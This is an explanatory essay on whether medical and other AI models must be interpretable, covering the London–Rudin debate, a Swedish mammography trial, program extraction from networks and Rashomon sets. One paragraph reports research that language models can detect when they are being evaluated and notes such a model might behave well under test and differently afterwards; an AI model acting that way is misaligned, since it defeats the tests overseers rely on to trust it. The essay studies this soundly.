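Doctors have long trusted treatments they couldn't explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Experience of their effects justified these treatments.

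Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early because those people had more lung cancer and a higher death rate than the comparison group. Many drugs with a persuasive theory behind them never won approval. London also cited figures showing that about nine in ten drugs that enter development fail to win it.

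London thinks people can reasonably expect structural engineers to give reasons, because engineers know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Medical researchers know much less about the causes of disease, and a doctor's own judgement can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. He concluded that always preferring simpler models, without assurance that their benefits offset any loss of accuracy, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

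He attached conditions to this. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular uses. Developers should test it on varied data and compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should keep checking its accuracy after they adopt it.

London and Rudin disagree less than London's language suggests. He objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, while her rule applies only when the simple model performs equally well. They do differ on how valuable it is to be able to follow a model's reasoning. London warned that people who can read a model's associations may mistake them for causes. If the clinic's points score shows that patients who book far ahead miss more appointments, a manager might wrongly assume that shorter waits would prevent missed appointments. But some benefits of a readable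 model, such as making typing errors easier to spot, don't depend on knowing the causes.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability. She finds the concept unclear and argues that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as detecting discrimination, which they can often achieve in other ways. ProPublica's work on COMPAS partly supports her. Its reporters found the racial gap in false alarms by counting outcomes, without seeing the formula. They could not tell from these counts which inputs produced the gap, and that question was the subject of the later dispute over race.

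Some who share London's view accept Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but not her proposal to replace the black box. HealthExec, a trade publication, describes an article in which Boris Babic of the University of Toronto, Glenn Cohen of Harvard and their colleagues object instead to requiring the explanations. They note that when developers fit a simpler function to explain a black box, the black box still makes the decisions, typically because it is the most accurate model available.

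### A randomized trial of mammography

The MASAI trial in Sweden is close to the kind of test London asked for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method there, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

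In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Nobody had to understand how it calculated its scores.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse than standard reading.

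| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end fell just inside the 20% margin, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, reports that the radiologists' reading workload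 also fell by 44%.

These numbers don't show how much the women benefited. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Some would have turned up at that round, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the gain is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. In *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, who led the study, told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths take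 so long to evaluate.

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can benefit from software whose calculations its staff do not understand. It is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to such software, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly advises against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

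Sánchez, however, describes a trial in which a deep-learning system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. These results met the targets set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Neither trial compared the software with an interpretable model, so the trials don't show whether a hospital could have had the same results from a simpler one. Rudin's rule would still require that comparison.

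### Conditions that change after the test

A test result applies to the system and conditions that researchers tested. MASAI took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A much larger trial in England will test how far AI support helps elsewhere. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

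Software can also change before a trial's results arrive. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. It looks better, but switching to it could also change how many examinations go to a second radiologist. An old trial of software is therefore less useful than an old trial of aspirin, because aspirin tablets stay the same from year to year.

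The philosopher Thomas Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that results carry over to new settings, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with machines.

There is evidence of both problems. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the wrong one as more at risk 37% of the time. Staff who used the model routinely had not noticed the decline. Researchers found the fault by running another test rather than by reading the model, so the case supports London's call for continued checks at least as much as it supports interpretability.

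In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The model's own score would have been a misleading guide to how much it helped those doctors. Using a system may also change how well people work without it. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. That design can't rule out other causes. If AI use did cause the decline, a trial that begins with doctors who have never used the software won't show how they would cope if it failed after they had used it routinely.

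Unlike a drug, a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use well above chance, though less reliably than people. A model that detects a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

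Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. Test awareness makes this argument stronger than it is for mammography, because studying the internal workings might reveal a difference that the answers don't show, but it doesn't make the system any easier to understand. Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, thinks that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, and that this matters less than it seems because models can be useful even when the explanations of them are wrong. That view is easier to accept for software that sorts mammograms, where doctors eventually learn which cancers it missed, than for a system whose worst failures may not appear in any test.

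## The view that trained networks can be translated into short programs

Some researchers think that training leaves an algorithm in a network's weights, and that people can recover it and write it down as a program. They hope to do this instead of replacing large networks with simple models or trusting the networks based on their test results. If they are right, a trained network may already contain the compact rules for recognising objects that programmers never managed to write.

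In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this view the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that had only memorised its training examples couldn't generalise, meaning answer correctly on new inputs, so one that does generalise must reflect regularities in the data. Anything with regularities has a description shorter than a full list of its outputs.

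They also say that for such a description to be faithful, its intermediate results should match the network's at each layer. It should also be "runnable", meaning detailed enough for someone to turn it into working code.

The argument from generalisation is too weak to establish the hypothesis. The weights of a large language model are already shorter than a list of its answers to every possible question, yet nobody can follow them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that some networks may memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on examples. Researchers have produced short programs either by copying a network's behaviour or by reading its weights.

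### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Copying is the older method. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that put questions to a trained network and built a decision tree from the answers. The clinic's small network can illustrate the procedure:

1. Query the network. An analyst runs it on the eight kinds of patient and records its answers.
2. Grow a tree. An algorithm finds the question that best separates the yes answers from the no answers, then does the same within each branch. Here two questions are enough: did the patient miss an appointment last year, and if so, is *b* (the input for a long booking) above 0.5?
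3. Label new points. The analyst makes up inputs that were not in the first batch, such as patients with a missing booking date, for whom *b* is 0.5. The network labels these too.
4. Measure fidelity. There are now 12 kinds of patient, and the tree matches the network on 11 of them, or 92%. It is wrong about patients aged 25 or over who missed an appointment last year and have no booking date.
5. Grow the tree again with the new labels. It now matches all 12, but it needs four questions, one of them about age.

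Step 3 takes almost no time because the clinic can get the network's prediction for any imaginary patient at once, whereas it has to wait weeks to find out whether a real patient turns up.

The larger problem is the size of the tree. Each question in an ordinary tree concerns one input, while a network can combine several. Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs yes when they add up to more than 1. On a square plot of the two numbers, the border between yes and no is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the tree needs 9 questions to match the network 95% of the time, 49 for 99% and 499 for 99.9%. As with Lipton's tree with a million endpoints, a person would still answer only a small share of the questions for any one case, about nine of the 499.

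Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted this kind of copying to networks that act repeatedly, such as game players. A tree that imitates a game player can make one wrong move and end up in a position that the network never reaches, where the tree has no examples to imitate. Their method, VIPER, first builds a tree from the network's own games. To get the missing examples, it then lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in each position the tree reached. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, builds a new tree and repeats the cycle, keeping the best tree at the end.

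VIPER also gives more weight to positions where a bad move would do more harm, so that the tree can use its questions on those positions. It measures the harm by how much higher the network values its own choice than the worst available move. Bastani and colleagues report trees about a tenth of the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier method that ignores these values. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

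They wanted to prove things about the trees, which is much easier than proving them about networks. They tried to prove that the tree for simplified Pong would never lose, but found a starting position from which it did. The proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer. The tree had a perfect score before anyone found this fault, so the case is a good example of how a readable copy can help find faults that testing misses.

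These trees work less well as descriptions for people. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER grows trees with many nodes, and that deep trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance, so part of their size is due to the method. The Pong tree also took the positions of the game's objects as input, not the pixels on the screen, so a separate system would have to recognise the objects, as with the social media feed.

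A tree can also play well without playing like the network. *MoËT* (2019), which tests VIPER against a method that combines several trees, therefore measures a tree's score separately from its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network's play. A good score is enough if the tree will replace the network, but predicting the network requires high fidelity. Even high fidelity doesn't make a tree faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, so copying can meet their standard only by luck.

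### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues recovered an algorithm from a network's weights. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, as a clock does with 12. For example, 60 plus 80 is 140, so the answer is 27.

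There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got those right and almost all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it became nearly perfect on the pairs it had not trained on, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The network has over 200,000 weights, many more than the number of answers in the whole addition table, yet the researchers found that it follows a compact procedure:

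1. It converts each number into angles. For a frequency *w*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It uses five main frequencies, each equal to 2πk/113, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying cosines and sines, using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it calculates cos(w(a+b−c)) at each frequency and adds up the results.
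4. It outputs the *c* with the highest total.

This works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when a+b−c is zero or a multiple of 113. Only the correct answer therefore scores 1 at every frequency. The program doesn't need a separate operation to take the remainder, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At *k* = 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps come to 112/113, almost a complete turn. An answer that is wrong by eight therefore scores nearly as well as the right one. The other frequencies separate them, as these totals for 60 + 80 show (they count the five frequencies equally, which the network does only roughly):

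| Possible answer *c* | Score at *k* = 14 alone | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing components of the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions markedly worse, while removing everything except those five improved them, cutting the loss (a measure of error) by 70%. They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. These results are much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a match between outputs, because they concern the intermediate steps. The evidence is not quite complete, because the other 79 units fitted less well and the sum of cosines explains only 95% of the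 variation in the scores.

Anyone who knows what the network does can replace it with an instruction to add the numbers and take the remainder. The replacement is exact, shorter and faster, as one would expect from Rudin's argument. But it doesn't describe how the network works. Someone could use the account with cosines, but not this instruction, to predict what would happen if a fault removed one of the frequencies.

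The faithful description is also much harder to simulate. A person using it would have to calculate five cosines for each of 113 possible answers, or 565 in all, and then compare the totals, which is well beyond the limit Slack and colleagues suspected. Anyone can do the sum and the remainder in a few seconds, but that description is unfaithful to the network. Recovering a network's algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee a model that people can follow.

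A description of one network may not fit another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight frequencies, and that other researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. The paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share. Some evidence suggests that the trigonometric method is not limited to transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds it in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of the answer, at least in a simplified setting with one picture per number.

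### Extracting programs automatically

Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models would require automation. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, an automatic system that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next.

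MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its outputs. Next it looks for clusters among the hidden states. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as the four combinations of two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS can then write the network's behaviour as a small table and search for the shortest formula that reproduces it. For this network, the resulting program was the method children learn for adding in columns. The researchers used a separate tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no finite set of tests could establish.

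MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, tried to write programs from examples of the same tasks and solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

The failures are informative because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Each remaining task had a flawless network and, as far as anyone could tell, a short program that could do the same job. Yet MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Some hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values. Other networks used continuous quantities, for example to track which number had appeared most often, so they had no small set of states to find.

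Code extracted from a network can also be hard to read. One network computed the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplifying step, MIPS produced a program that started from values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updated its variables with formulas like b − c − d − e + x + 480. The program gives correct sums, but a reader would struggle to see why. With the simplifying step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

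In January 2026, Zhang, Bi and colleagues extended this approach to transformers with a second system, described in *Weights to Code*. They argue that ordinary transformers are hard to translate because they store many features in the same units. Their Discrete Transformer keeps each quantity as a separate number. One kind of component can only fetch a number from elsewhere in the list, and another normally does arithmetic on two numbers at a time. Training gradually forces each component to settle on specific inputs. An algorithm then identifies what each fetching component retrieves, fits a formula to each arithmetic component, and combines the results into a program.

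On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. Neither system solved three of the tasks, and the Discrete Transformer's program for binary addition was right only 99% of the time. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities that MIPS cannot handle, such as modelling a swinging weight that gradually slows down. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so these much higher success rates aren't directly comparable with 32 out of 62.

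The Discrete Transformer is closer to Rudin's approach than to translation, because its designers built in the constraints that make it readable. Someone with an ordinary transformer would have to train a new model to use this method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some of what a transformer can do in exchange for interpretability, and that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

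The constraints also affect which program the model learns. The model normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two neighbouring numbers. After the researchers removed the arithmetic components, it learned to pick out and copy the larger number instead, and produced the same outputs.

### Using a proof to measure understanding

Researchers can easily overestimate how well they understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. A correct account of a network should help researchers prove its accuracy with less computation than running it on every possible input.

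They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying whatever has the most weight. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. With 16.8 million possible inputs, it is still practical to try them all, so Gross and colleagues could compare each proof with the true accuracy:

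| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of how the network weights and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof can skip most inputs because if one of these networks is right on certain simple lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists made from them. The third proof also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike, since they get so little weight, and assumes the worst case for what they might contribute. The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks.

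A guarantee covers every input, including the rare ones that random tests miss. But a guarantee of 70.2% accuracy is weak for a network that is right 99.92% of the time. The gap comes from the parts of the network that the account leaves out. These parts have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that their small effects all add up in the most damaging way. In some versions, this reduced the guarantee to almost nothing.

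Gross and colleagues found that closer-fitting accounts of a network gave better guarantees, which supports their use of proofs as a measure of understanding. They also suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. This is a serious problem for the view that trained networks can be translated into short programs. "Give the largest number the most weight and copy it" describes what the network does, but the network's reliability also depends on thousands of small quantities cancelling out, which the short program can't explain.

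### Tasks with known answers

Researchers have translated only small networks from their weights. A terabyte holds about two million times as many weights as the modular addition network has. The networks for finding the largest of four numbers have one layer and lack the block of units that does much of the calculation in an ordinary transformer.

The choice of tasks matters even more than size. Nanda and colleagues could calculate every correct answer before they trained anything, and Gross and colleagues knew that their networks should output the maximum. Michaud and colleagues wrote their list of tasks by hand and favoured ones whose known algorithms they expected a network to learn easily. In nearly every case, people already knew a short program for the task, so we can't infer from the success rates how often a trained network contains one when nobody knows of any. VIPER's trees are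 a partial exception, since nobody wrote them in advance, but a programmer could write a decent Pong player by making the paddle follow the ball.

Knowing the answer also helped researchers recognise it, as with modular multiplication. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier studies found a confusing mixture of all frequencies in networks trained on this task, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper argues that the mixture appeared because those studies used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, the network shows a few clean frequencies, as it does for addition.

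The network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents to get 3⁵, and look up its remainder, which is 5. Mathematicians have long known this method, so researchers knew what to look for. A network that used an equally neat method nobody has invented yet would probably still look disordered to them.

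Ayonrinde and Jaburi call ideas that a network uses but people can't understand "alien concepts". They say that interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how a system of the relevant kind behaves, given enough time and good tools, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. They don't argue for either form, and leave it to others to state the principle precisely and to prove or refute it. Arithmetic puzzles can't settle the question, because every concept in them came from people. Language models are a better test, because nobody has written a short program for what they do.

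## Whether a model simple enough to follow loses accuracy

Researchers have translated only small networks into programs, so anyone who wants a lending or medical model that people can follow usually has to train a simple one from the start. How much Rudin and London disagree in practice depends on how often these simple models are as accurate as black boxes.

### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman, whom Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, thought simple models were usually less accurate. His 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics contrasted statisticians, who wrote down an equation for how the data arose, with machine learning researchers, who used whatever predicted best. He favoured the second approach but thought it sacrificed simplicity. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave decision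 trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, predicts better, but he accepted that doctors could not interpret fifty trees joined together.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. She infers from his examples that he used "simple" to mean linear models and trees built with CART, a method he and his colleagues published in 1984.

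Linear models are often too rigid. A linear model that uses age must add or subtract the same amount of risk for every extra year, but the risk that someone will commit another crime falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM) can follow that shape. It has a separate curve for each variable and predicts by adding up one value from each curve.

CART can miss accurate trees because it picks one question at a time, always the one with the largest immediate benefit. Suppose a drug works only for patients who have exactly one of two genes, and half of all patients have each gene, independently of the other. Asking about either gene alone leaves the success rate at 50%, so neither question has an immediate benefit, even though a tree that asks about both is always right. Newer algorithms search over whole trees instead, and Rudin says they can find small, accurate ones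 within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She thinks Breiman wrongly attributed CART's limits to decision trees in general.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac and Co., had already reported the opposite experience in a comment on Breiman's paper. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights built by another researcher at the company. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for tables of data about noisy events, and she and her colleagues have a mathematical argument for why.

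### Why a large set of good models should include simple ones

The argument concerns the Rashomon set, the group of nearly best models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it formally:

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to ten questions deep. L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. If f* is wrong in 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 21% of cases.

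Now take a complex class with a simpler class inside it. The complex class might be all linear models, and the simpler class all points scores, which are linear models with a few whole-number weights. The argument assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ across the possible inputs. It then goes as follows:

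1. Draw a ball of radius δ around a complex model, so that it contains every model within that distance. By assumption, one of these is simple.
2. If the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is a good one.
3. If several such balls fit inside the set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model.
4. The largest number of balls that fit, with their centres more than 2δ apart, is the 2δ-packing number. The set therefore contains at least that many simple models.

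For example, suppose the clinic phones everyone who booked more than a certain number of days ahead. The complex class allows any cutoff, such as 23.7 days, while the simple class allows only whole weeks. If the distance between two rules is the difference between their cutoffs, every cutoff is within 3.5 days of a whole week, so δ is 3.5 and each ball is a stretch of seven days. If every cutoff from 20 to 50 days is good enough, four such stretches fit into the range without overlapping, so by the argument there are at least four good whole-week cutoffs. (There are five: 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49 days.) If only cutoffs from 22 to 27 days are good enough, no seven-day stretch fits, and in fact none of the good cutoffs is a whole number of weeks.

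Semenova and colleagues also assume that two models at distance *d* differ in error by at most *Kd*, for some constant *K*. The simple model nearest to the best complex one therefore has an error at most *Kδ* higher, so at least one simple model is good enough whenever *Kδ* is no larger than the margin θ. Where the error rises more slowly than this worst case, the Rashomon set is larger, bigger balls fit inside it, and a cruder class of simple models is enough.

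The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely the simple class approximates the complex one. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and a collection of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But the approximation theorems that Semenova and colleagues cite give much weaker guarantees when there are many variables. One covers functions that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, much as a tree gives one answer at each endpoint. With *N* cells and *d* variables, its upper bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving that bound takes twice as many cells with one variable, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many with ten. Real data may be easier than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an accurate tree will be small enough to follow.

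In these theorems, a class of models is "simpler" in a technical sense, roughly that it contains less variety. Rudin's standard is that a model should fit on an index card or a piece of paper. A class can be simpler in the technical sense even if every accurate model in it is hundreds of pages long.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for real models and data, so they suggest an indirect sign. If many standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and looking for a simple model is then worth the considerable computation it takes. On the FICO credit data, for example, very different methods were about equally accurate.

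They also tested trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. In all 52, as the model class became more complex, the error of the best model first fell, then stayed roughly constant while the proportion of good models in the class shrank. This suggests that extra complexity soon stops reducing error, at least within these two families of models.

A small class of models is more likely to include a good one when a larger proportion of models are good. Semenova and colleagues calculate this for an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models to have a similar chance.

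Algorithms can now list all the good models in some simple classes. One of them produced 1,365 small trees for the Florida recidivism data. But "good" here means good relative to the best model in the same class, so the trees must be compared directly with a black box to find out whether any of them is as accurate.

### How noise makes good models more common

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many datasets have large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are noisy. This noise may come from chance events in people's lives or from clerical errors.

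A small calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 7%, and clerks then record the wrong outcome in a random 20% of cases. The first model now appears wrong where it made a mistake and the clerk didn't, or where the clerk made a mistake and it didn't. That is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23% of cases. The same calculation for the second model gives 24.2%. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, so with a margin of 1.5 points the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set. (Estimates that Semenova and colleagues cite put the share of noisy labels in real datasets between 8% and 38.5%.)

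They also describe a longer path, which includes the analyst's reaction:

1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample to another. For the first model above, the variance per case rises from 0.05 × 0.95, about 0.05, to 0.23 × 0.77, about 0.18.
2. Models then fit more of the accidents in their training data and do worse on new data.
3. The analyst notices this when checking the model on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
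4. A larger proportion of the models in the simpler class are good, so there may be even simpler ones among them.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise. When they added more noise to four real datasets, the standard checks led to shallower trees. They found support for the last step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones.

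Noise hides the detail that would have given a complex model its advantage, but it doesn't make a simple model better. How much it hides depends partly on the amount of data. In their formula for how far a model's performance can drop on new data, the part that depends on noise shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so 100 times as many records make it a tenth as large. A national insurer may therefore be able to use a more complex model than a single hospital can, even if both predict the same illness.

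They also found that good models tend to disagree more about individual cases when there is more noise. Two lenders could use equally accurate models and still refuse different people. Replacing a black box with a simple model may leave average accuracy unchanged, but it can still change which applicants are refused.

Rudin separates these problems from those with nearly certain answers, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in this second category, and agrees that very complex networks dominate both. The Rashomon effect may be weaker there, so her argument gives little reason to expect a simple model to perform as well.

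A task without noise can still have a simple model, though. Addition modulo 113 has no noise, and a one-line instruction replaces the network that learned it. Noise doesn't guarantee a simple model either. Language models learn by predicting the next word, a task that is noisy in Rudin's sense because more than one word can usually follow a given text. Complex networks still do far better at it than simple models, probably because no known class of simple models comes close to them, so the assumption about δ fails. The networks also learn from so much text that they can pick up fine detail without overfitting.

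### Manhole fires in New York

Rudin says she came to value interpretable models through a project she began in 2007 on New York City's power grid. Her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The data were extremely noisy and included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

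The team could show the logistic regression models to power engineers, whose comments helped it find faults in the data and define the problem better. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate overall, though she doesn't say by how much.

A test that gives every method the same finished dataset would miss this benefit. The case is good evidence for using a readable model during development, but weaker evidence for choosing one as the final model, because the team could also have trained a black box on the data the engineers had corrected. The earlier result that the complex methods had no advantage is a reason not to do so. Rudin could also reply that data keep changing, so people may need to find new faults after the model is in use.

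### How much accuracy black boxes add

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares interpretable models with two strong black boxes, XGBoost and LightGBM, on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Both are popular programs for boosted trees, which build many small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Of the tasks, 24 use real data on subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 use artificial data.

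The four interpretable models include an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that learns its curves by boosting and stores them as lookup tables, with extra tables for some pairs of variables. Another is RuleFit, which extracts rules from a collection of trees and gives each a weight. The other two are versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, which looks for pairs of variables that are informative only together, like the two genes above, and limits how many patterns the final model may contain.

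The measure is AUC, the same scale on which the sepsis model scored 0.63.

| Model | AUC, all 40 datasets | AUC, 24 real datasets | Average number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 0.8980 | 120 |

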